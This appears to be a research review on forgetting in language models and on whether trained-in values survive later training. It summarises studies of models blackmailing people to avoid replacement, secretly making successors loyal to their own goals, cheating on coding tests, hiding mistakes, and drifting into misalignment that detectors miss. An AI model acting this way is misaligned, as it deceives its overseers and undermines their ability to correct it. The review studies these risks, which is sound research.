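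The comparison isn't quite fair, because reinforcement learning gets a target that includes the old behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning gets data that leaves it out. Supervised fine-tuning would also keep the old behaviour if it were trained on the same mixture of old and new behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the original model could add old behaviour to reinforcement learning's target, but Chen and colleagues found little forgetting even without one. The theory explains why old examples help, but not why ordinary reinforcement learning seems to need so few of them.

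When a model trains on its own answers, there is a practical risk that a batch will contain no old behaviour, so the update may not take that behaviour into account. If only 1% of the model's behaviour is old, a batch of 64 answers has about a 53% chance of containing none. Drawing 10% of the samples from old examples, and the rest from the model as before, lowers that chance to about 0.06%.

Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause less forgetting than supervised training. When a model had separate clusters of old and new behaviour, training that resembled reinforcement learning kept the old cluster largely intact. When it had only one cluster, which had to move or stretch, this training caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training did. The researchers think language models are more like the case with separate clusters.

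### Counting individual questions

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers while gaining others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training, question by question. It counts a question as forgotten if the answer went from right to wrong, and as gained if it went from wrong to right.

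Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the researchers also corrected for guessing. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards, having lost 15 correct answers and gained five. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it should guess right about once for every three wrong answers, so its 20 wrong answers before training suggest about 6.7 lucky ones. About 30% of those lucky answers should be wrong after training, which accounts for two of the 15 losses. Forgetting is therefore 13% after the correction. A similar correction reduces the gain from 5% to 3%.

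The table shows corrected results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, with the percentage of questions forgotten followed by the percentage gained.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to follow instructions | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| The same, for coding models | 13.0 / 7.4 | 10.9 / 9.3 | 8.9 / 8.6 | 8.4 / 7.6 |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 / 5.1 | 7.6 / 6.2 | 8.0 / 4.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
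| Brief training on worked reasoning | not tested | 7.7 / 9.1 | 5.3 / 7.2 | 3.9 / 6.2 |

Larger models usually forgot less, even though they knew more answers to begin with. During further pretraining on code, however, forgetting rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then fell.

The totals combine large gains on some subjects with losses on others. One 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 learned to answer 50% of the mathematics questions that required a written answer, but forgot 19% of a group of questions about sport and films. Narrow training did the most damage. A model trained heavily on mathematics forgot the answers to 29% of all questions and learned to answer another 4%.

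Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models they compared also differed in their starting points and training data, so this doesn't refute the controlled experiments. One model trained with reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-2, forgot only 1.3% of questions but gained only 1.4%, so it barely changed. Still, their result suggests that the breadth of the training data may matter more in practice than the choice of method.

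### Whether the lost abilities are still there

Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how models answered. When Harmon and colleagues asked a coding model who had been president of the United States, it might reply with a program that contained the answer, which scoring software could easily miss. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting from specialised pretraining. The main results already allow for this, but Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer may still reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model has.

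Other researchers have recovered abilities more directly. Chen and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which suggest that a little retraining can revive forgotten behaviours. They also cite Suhas Kotha and colleagues, who argue that a fine-tuned model often misidentifies the task and that a suitable prompt can correct this. In these cases the ability was probably inaccessible rather than erased, like the object memories that mice recovered after a short reminder.

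Quick relearning is not conclusive, however, because a model that knows a lot about related subjects might learn the ability quickly anyway. A proper test needs a comparison with a similar model that never had the ability, and such a model is expensive to train.

*HyperRepair* (2026) describes a way to restore general abilities by adding a new pathway to a fine-tuned model while leaving its existing weights unchanged. The pathway might make abilities still stored in those weights usable again or replace abilities that were lost, so recovery alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased them. Another repair method, averaging a model's weights with those of its earlier version, is unreliable. Harmon and colleagues found that it helped slightly when the weights had changed by about 2%, but after a change of about 20%, the averaged model often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer.

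Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what may happen inside a network when it forgets. They assume that a network represents each feature, such as "yellow", as a direction in the activity of a layer's units. Suppose "yellow" activates the first of a layer's two units, and the next layer detects it from that unit's activity. If training rotates the feature so that it activates only the second unit, the next layer no longer detects it. The information is intact, and adjusting the next layer would make it usable again.

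A feature can also fade, or rotate until it overlaps with others. Masip and colleagues measure how much of a layer's capacity belongs to a feature with the formula

capacity = (v · v)² / sum over all features of (v · u)²

The vector v gives the feature's direction and strength, and u stands for each feature in turn, including v. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If "yellow" is (1, 0) and the only other feature is (0.6, 0.8), the capacity of "yellow" is 1 / (1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If "yellow" fades to half its strength, its capacity falls to 0.41. Later layers can't restore lost capacity, so losing it is closer to erasure.

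Masip and colleagues tested the account on a small image network that learned five pairs of categories in turn. They rebuilt the final step of the network to match where the important features had moved. This restored accuracy on the first pair but improved it only slightly on the others, which suggests that fading caused most of the forgetting. However, features in the earlier layers they examined grew stronger, so some information may have survived there. The experiment was small, used only approximate methods for finding features and involved no reinforcement learning.

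Evidence from language models is less specific. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that early layers in ten models spread their attention more widely after training on a series of tasks. We can't tell from this alone whether the models could recover what they lost. Some forgotten abilities are clearly recoverable, but nobody has established what share.

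### Retention without reconstruction

A language model that keeps its old abilities during reinforcement learning does so because the updates leave most of its earlier behaviour in place. It does not rebuild that behaviour from partial traces, the way someone retelling "The War of the Ghosts" rebuilds the story from the parts they remember.

Replay is a closer parallel to human memory. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model learned four operations on three-digit numbers, such as adding and sorting, one after another. Replaying past data during later training greatly reduced forgetting. The paper also considers replay that the model generates itself, which is more like rebuilding the past. But developers have to add replay to the training, and the models in the 2025 experiments retained their abilities without it.

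The evidence that forgetting helped these models is even weaker. On Countdown, the Llama model trained with GRPO gained more than twice as much as the supervised one and lost nothing on other tasks. The supervised models improved more at following instructions and also forgot more, but nobody showed that the forgetting contributed to the learning. Forgetting could help a mouse in the reversal experiments because its memory of the old platform could lead it to the wrong place, but knowledge of films has no obvious way of interfering with arithmetic.

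Richards and Frankland compared weight decay to useful forgetting in brains. In Masip and colleagues' analysis, however, it also weakens features that the new task doesn't use, even if the network will need them later.

Forgetting might still help if the old ability conflicted with the new task, but most of these experiments tested abilities unrelated to it. Researchers could test this better by changing the correct answers to some questions the model already knew, then comparing models that had learned the new answers equally well. If the models that had forgotten more of the outdated material also made fewer mistakes on new questions, the forgetting might have helped. Researchers would still need to check that those models hadn't also lost abilities worth keeping.

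## Values trained in early and then followed by reinforcement learning

Experiments on forgetting in language models mostly measure knowledge and skills. Several research groups have tested dispositions closer to values, such as whether a model would deceive its developers to protect itself. They instill these dispositions early, usually by training the model on documents about how AI systems behave, and then check what remains after later training. Their results conflict, partly because early training can fail in two ways. Its effects may fade as training continues, or they may never have generalized to the situations the researchers test.

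### Stories about AI

Developers call a model aligned if it acts as they intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes misaligned systems that lie or seize power. A language model learns to predict this text, so if someone then tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the systems the text describes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. The other two got ordinary web text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news stories, research papers and film summaries about an AI facing a difficult choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in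 the other's.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
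|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most material about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate about two million conversations, then underwent preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text.

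The effects of the early training lasted, but post-training may not have tested them much. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a method leading developers now rely on heavily.

The documents did not have to come at the start of training. After post-training, a model trained on good documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before post-training.

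### The same documents before reinforcement learning

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues added the missing stage. They took a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and trained it on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained a second version on documents about badly behaved AI and gave a third no midtraining.

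All three versions then learned to solve mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. They tested the finished models in three ways:

- **Two-choice questions.** On the questions from the earlier study, the model with good documents did best and the model with bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on questions that the documents had not covered.
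- **Conversations.** The models with good and bad documents scored about the same on five of seven tests. The one with good documents was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. But the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.
- **Agent tasks.** These tested whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. Averaged over all of them, the three models did not differ significantly.

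On the conversation tests, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the one trained without them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on text about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later in training.

The two studies differ in many ways that could explain their results.

| | Tice and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues |
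|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Documents | 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text throughout training | 340 million tokens after pretraining, with no other text |
| Later training | Imitation and preference optimisation, with safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
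| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks |

The amount and timing of the documents probably aren't the main reason the two studies' results differ, because in the first study, 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout it. The results conflict less than it first appears. Both groups found a difference on the two-choice questions that survived later training, and the effect was mostly missing from tests that the first study didn't include.

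It is therefore important to separate fading from a failure to generalise. Suppose the models trained on good and bad documents both score 85 on an agent test after reinforcement learning. If they scored 80 and 60 before it, their early difference disappeared during reinforcement learning. If they both scored 60, the documents had never affected this kind of task. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the models both before and after reinforcement learning. Even in the first case, the model trained on good documents hasn't forgotten anything that the test measures, because its score rose from 80 to 85 while the other model's rose from 60 to 85.

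OpenAI's results look more like a failure to generalise than fading, perhaps with some catching up. Every test came after the same amount of reinforcement learning, yet the documents had a weaker effect on tests that resembled them less. Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail also rose during reinforcement learning. On the two-choice questions, the score of the model with good documents stayed level or fell slightly, so any fading there was small.

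The group behind the first study has since become more cautious, acknowledging in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that alignment pretraining is not a universal solution once a model goes through the kind of post-training leading developers use. The group now aims to find early training whose effects survive reinforcement learning.

### A motive that a few examples could override

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case in which they could control what later training implied about a model's motives. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, whose fixed rules for sharing out the work never mention price, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

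The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, or about dispatchers who maximise profit.
2. Fine-tune it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.
3. Test it on cases in which the motives lead to different choices.

The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the second step but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

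The first model could still recite the charter's rules, and it still said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. Developers who tested it only in conversation would probably have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence, even without conflicting examples. Using a different model, the researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where both motives earned the same reward. After supervised fine-tuning, the model that had read about the charter made charter-following choices more often than a comparison model, by 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. The reward did not penalize following the charter, but choosing the cheapest crew is a simpler rule, and the comparison model also learned to prefer it.

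When the model reasoned before choosing, the charter had a moderate effect that declined slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted phrases it could only have learned from the charter documents but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, much of what it had learned remained but no longer determined what it did, which is more like losing access to a memory than having it erased.

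This need not contradict the finding that on-policy training does little harm to a model's other abilities. The charter competed directly with another way to earn the reward, while those abilities had no bearing on the new task.

The experiments also tested generalisation. In one version of the fine-tuning, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In a second setting, models were trained on text about an imaginary version of the Python programming language, and then on examples of some of its rules. As they trained on the examples, they followed the remaining rules less often, although nothing in the examples suggested that those rules were wrong.

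The settings were artificial, and most results come from a single training run per condition. Anthropic's experience with its Claude models has been more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training on two kinds of document before post-training. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and others were stories about AI systems that lived up to it. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The alignment gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve.

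One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's documents explain why a model should behave as they describe. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Claude on examples of an AI refusing to do something unethical. This only reduced misaligned behaviour in similar situations from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. But OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons, so this can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also rewards harmless behaviour in some of its reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. A better comparison would train models on each set of documents, then give them the same later training and tests.

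### Which stage of training matters most

If a value survives post-training, it may be because little of that training concerned it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models through post-training. They regularly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

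Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, often very early. A small Llama model was trained separately on two datasets, neither of which was meant to teach opinions. When it trained on real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. When it trained on artificial instructions, its neutrality barely changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

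Preference optimisation usually changed little after that. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar views. If 60% of the preferred answers support immigration and so do 60% of the rejected ones, making the preferred answers more likely doesn't consistently push the model in either direction. The researchers also built a dataset in which the two kinds of answer expressed clearly different views. Preference optimisation on this dataset could change the models' opinions, though the result depended on the algorithm.

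This suggests that the persistence Tice and colleagues found may have occurred simply because their preference data offered little contrast on deception or power-seeking. However, Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, and a model's stated opinion on immigration may reveal little about how it would act as an agent.

Other researchers argue that the earliest stage of training has a lasting effect on models because it uses much more data than later stages. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model needs fewer bits to encode text that it predicts well. They argue that when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment training, the disturbance would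 affect what the model learned in alignment training roughly 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The model would therefore tend to move back towards its pretraining behaviour.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes two predictions of this theory. A pretrained model should resist alignment, and a more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster when disturbed, because alignment has moved it further from its stable state. In experiments, models were easier to train out of alignment than into it, and larger models reverted faster at first. This resembles the return of extinguished fear, in which an old disposition outlasts the training that suppressed it.

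The theory depends on an assumption about how the training data is distributed, and Ji and colleagues did not test it across the full course of pretraining and alignment. The amount of data also can't be the only factor, since 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents in the trading experiment. Pretraining may have strengthened the effect of those examples, because it includes a great deal of text about profit and comes before any training on an invented charter. That might be why examples favouring profit had a larger effect than examples favouring the charter.

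Kutasov and colleagues think that gaps in safety training also matter. An earlier Claude model had learned to behave well mostly in conversations, not in tasks where it used software tools. In a fictional workplace with such tools and a reason to misbehave, it seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act like the AI characters in its pretraining data. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The model returned to old behaviour without forgetting what it had learned later, since the later training had never covered this situation.

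### Rewarding good behaviour directly

Reinforcement learning can also train values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data for an OpenAI model with difficult conversations. In these conversations, the model earned reward for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

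The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that it had not trained on, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In another run, the new conversations were all about health, but the model also became less likely to cheat on coding problems. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement.

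They then taught the model to give bad medical advice, to test whether its good behaviour would survive harmful training. Such narrow training can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how much scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Comparison model | Model rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
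| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The comparison model in this test had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might therefore have given the same protection. A fairer test compared the model rewarded for good traits with one given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, and used prompts instead of further training. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the average score fell by 0.12 for the model rewarded for good traits and by 0.25 for the other.

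The model also became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused. The researchers also warn that training that entrenches good dispositions might entrench bad ones too.

Early documents may give less protection against such harmful training. Tice and colleagues found that their good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

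### Losing good values and losing bad ones

Developers would want a model to lose some of the early dispositions in these experiments. In the first study, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which gives post-training an easier target.

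The trading experiment shows that an AI can lose a good value in much the same way as a bad one. The researchers weakened both motives with the same procedure, replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the alternative. If the developers wanted the AI to follow the charter, losing that motive was damage, while losing the profit motive was an improvement.

Losing a good habit can also raise an agent's reward as much as losing a bad one. Suppose an agent has learned to ask before it deletes files, and also to hide its mistakes. Its next stage of training rewards only finished tasks. Both habits take time, and losing either one raises the share of tasks the agent finishes from 70% to 80%, so reinforcement learning will weaken both. Someone who saw only the scores could not say which habit the agent had lost.

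Both losses are adaptive if judged by reward, but only the loss of the habit of hiding mistakes is adaptive if judged by what the developer intended. A change in a person can also be judged by whether it serves her own aims. This is hard to judge for an agent, because training has changed the weights that produce its answers about its aims. Those answers also may not match its behaviour, since the dispatcher still endorsed the charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

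Whether the model's change of motive was justified depends on where the 164 examples came from. They might have been the developers' only clear statement of what they wanted, or mistakes that slipped into the data. They would look the same to the model either way.

### Drift after deployment

Most of these experiments tested the early values against only one or two further stages of training, but future agents may go on changing for months after release. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the hypothesis that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests.

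Their main argument compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in the pot is an unusual arrangement, and random motion tends to spread it out. An aligned system is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes to its weights or memory should tend to make it less aligned. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but some will escape their tests and should build up.

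A simplified version of one of their models shows how this could happen. Training can't see a model's alignment directly and relies on a detector:

reading = alignment + bias, up to a maximum of 1

The bias is the amount by which the detector's reading exceeds the actual alignment. Alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0. A random disturbance then lowers alignment by 0.1, and training raises the reading back to 1. Since alignment and bias affect the reading equally, training raises each by 0.05. After ten rounds of disturbance and training, the reading is still 1, but alignment has fallen to 0.5.

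Alignment can stay high instead of declining if fooling the detector also makes the model worse at its work, because training will then counteract the growing bias. Another of their simulations follows a population of agents and removes those that become detectably misaligned. The agents that drift fastest are removed first, so the population's drift slows. It may lose about as much alignment between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20.

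Clymer and colleagues also raise a serious objection to the comparison with heat. Developers will notice and correct open misalignment, so a system has to drift into hidden misalignment, which, like alignment, is an unusual arrangement. The argument works only if there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, a model can move from one to the other without performing worse, and long training tends to lead to whichever is more common. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiments that test these claims.

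The other evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, produced mostly harmless reasoning. When Clymer and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, its willingness to break laws for power or self-preservation hardly changed. A smaller OpenAI model became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably either wrong or describes a process too slow to matter in practice, though they don't rule it out for more capable systems.

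One reader replied that if later changes break a model's fine-tuning, the model will most likely go back to behaving like its pretrained version, which may be incoherent but is unlikely to pursue harmful goals. The same reader pointed out that if developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks and it becomes misaligned, it has learned what they rewarded rather than drifted.

That possibility is also the main worry in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, which discusses agents that keep learning after release. Safety training and testing currently come late in a model's development, so no later training changes the result. An agent that learns on the job in effect goes through another stage of training, with content its developers haven't chosen. A person whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about how she spends her time, and an agent that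 learns from similar incentives might change in the same way.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes two other ways such an agent's values could change. The agent might reflect on its values and replace them with a simpler principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians. Or one copy of the agent might pass new values to others through a shared memory.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety training is not protected from changes to a network's shared weights, so learning during deployment could damage it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment methods assume the model no longer changes.

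Neither the dispatcher experiment nor OpenAI's involved months of learning on the job. If real agents are as sensitive as the dispatcher, a small share of bad lessons could undo a lot of earlier training, and developers would find it much harder to screen an agent's daily work than a prepared dataset. The risk is smaller if directly rewarding good behaviour makes it as durable as OpenAI's results suggest.

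Developers could give an agent a little training in its intended character every day, or limit how much it may change from the version they tested. They could also have it store what it learns as readable text, which people can check and delete. If the agent learns by updating its weights instead, developers can still reload the tested version, but doing so would erase the useful lessons along with the harmful ones.
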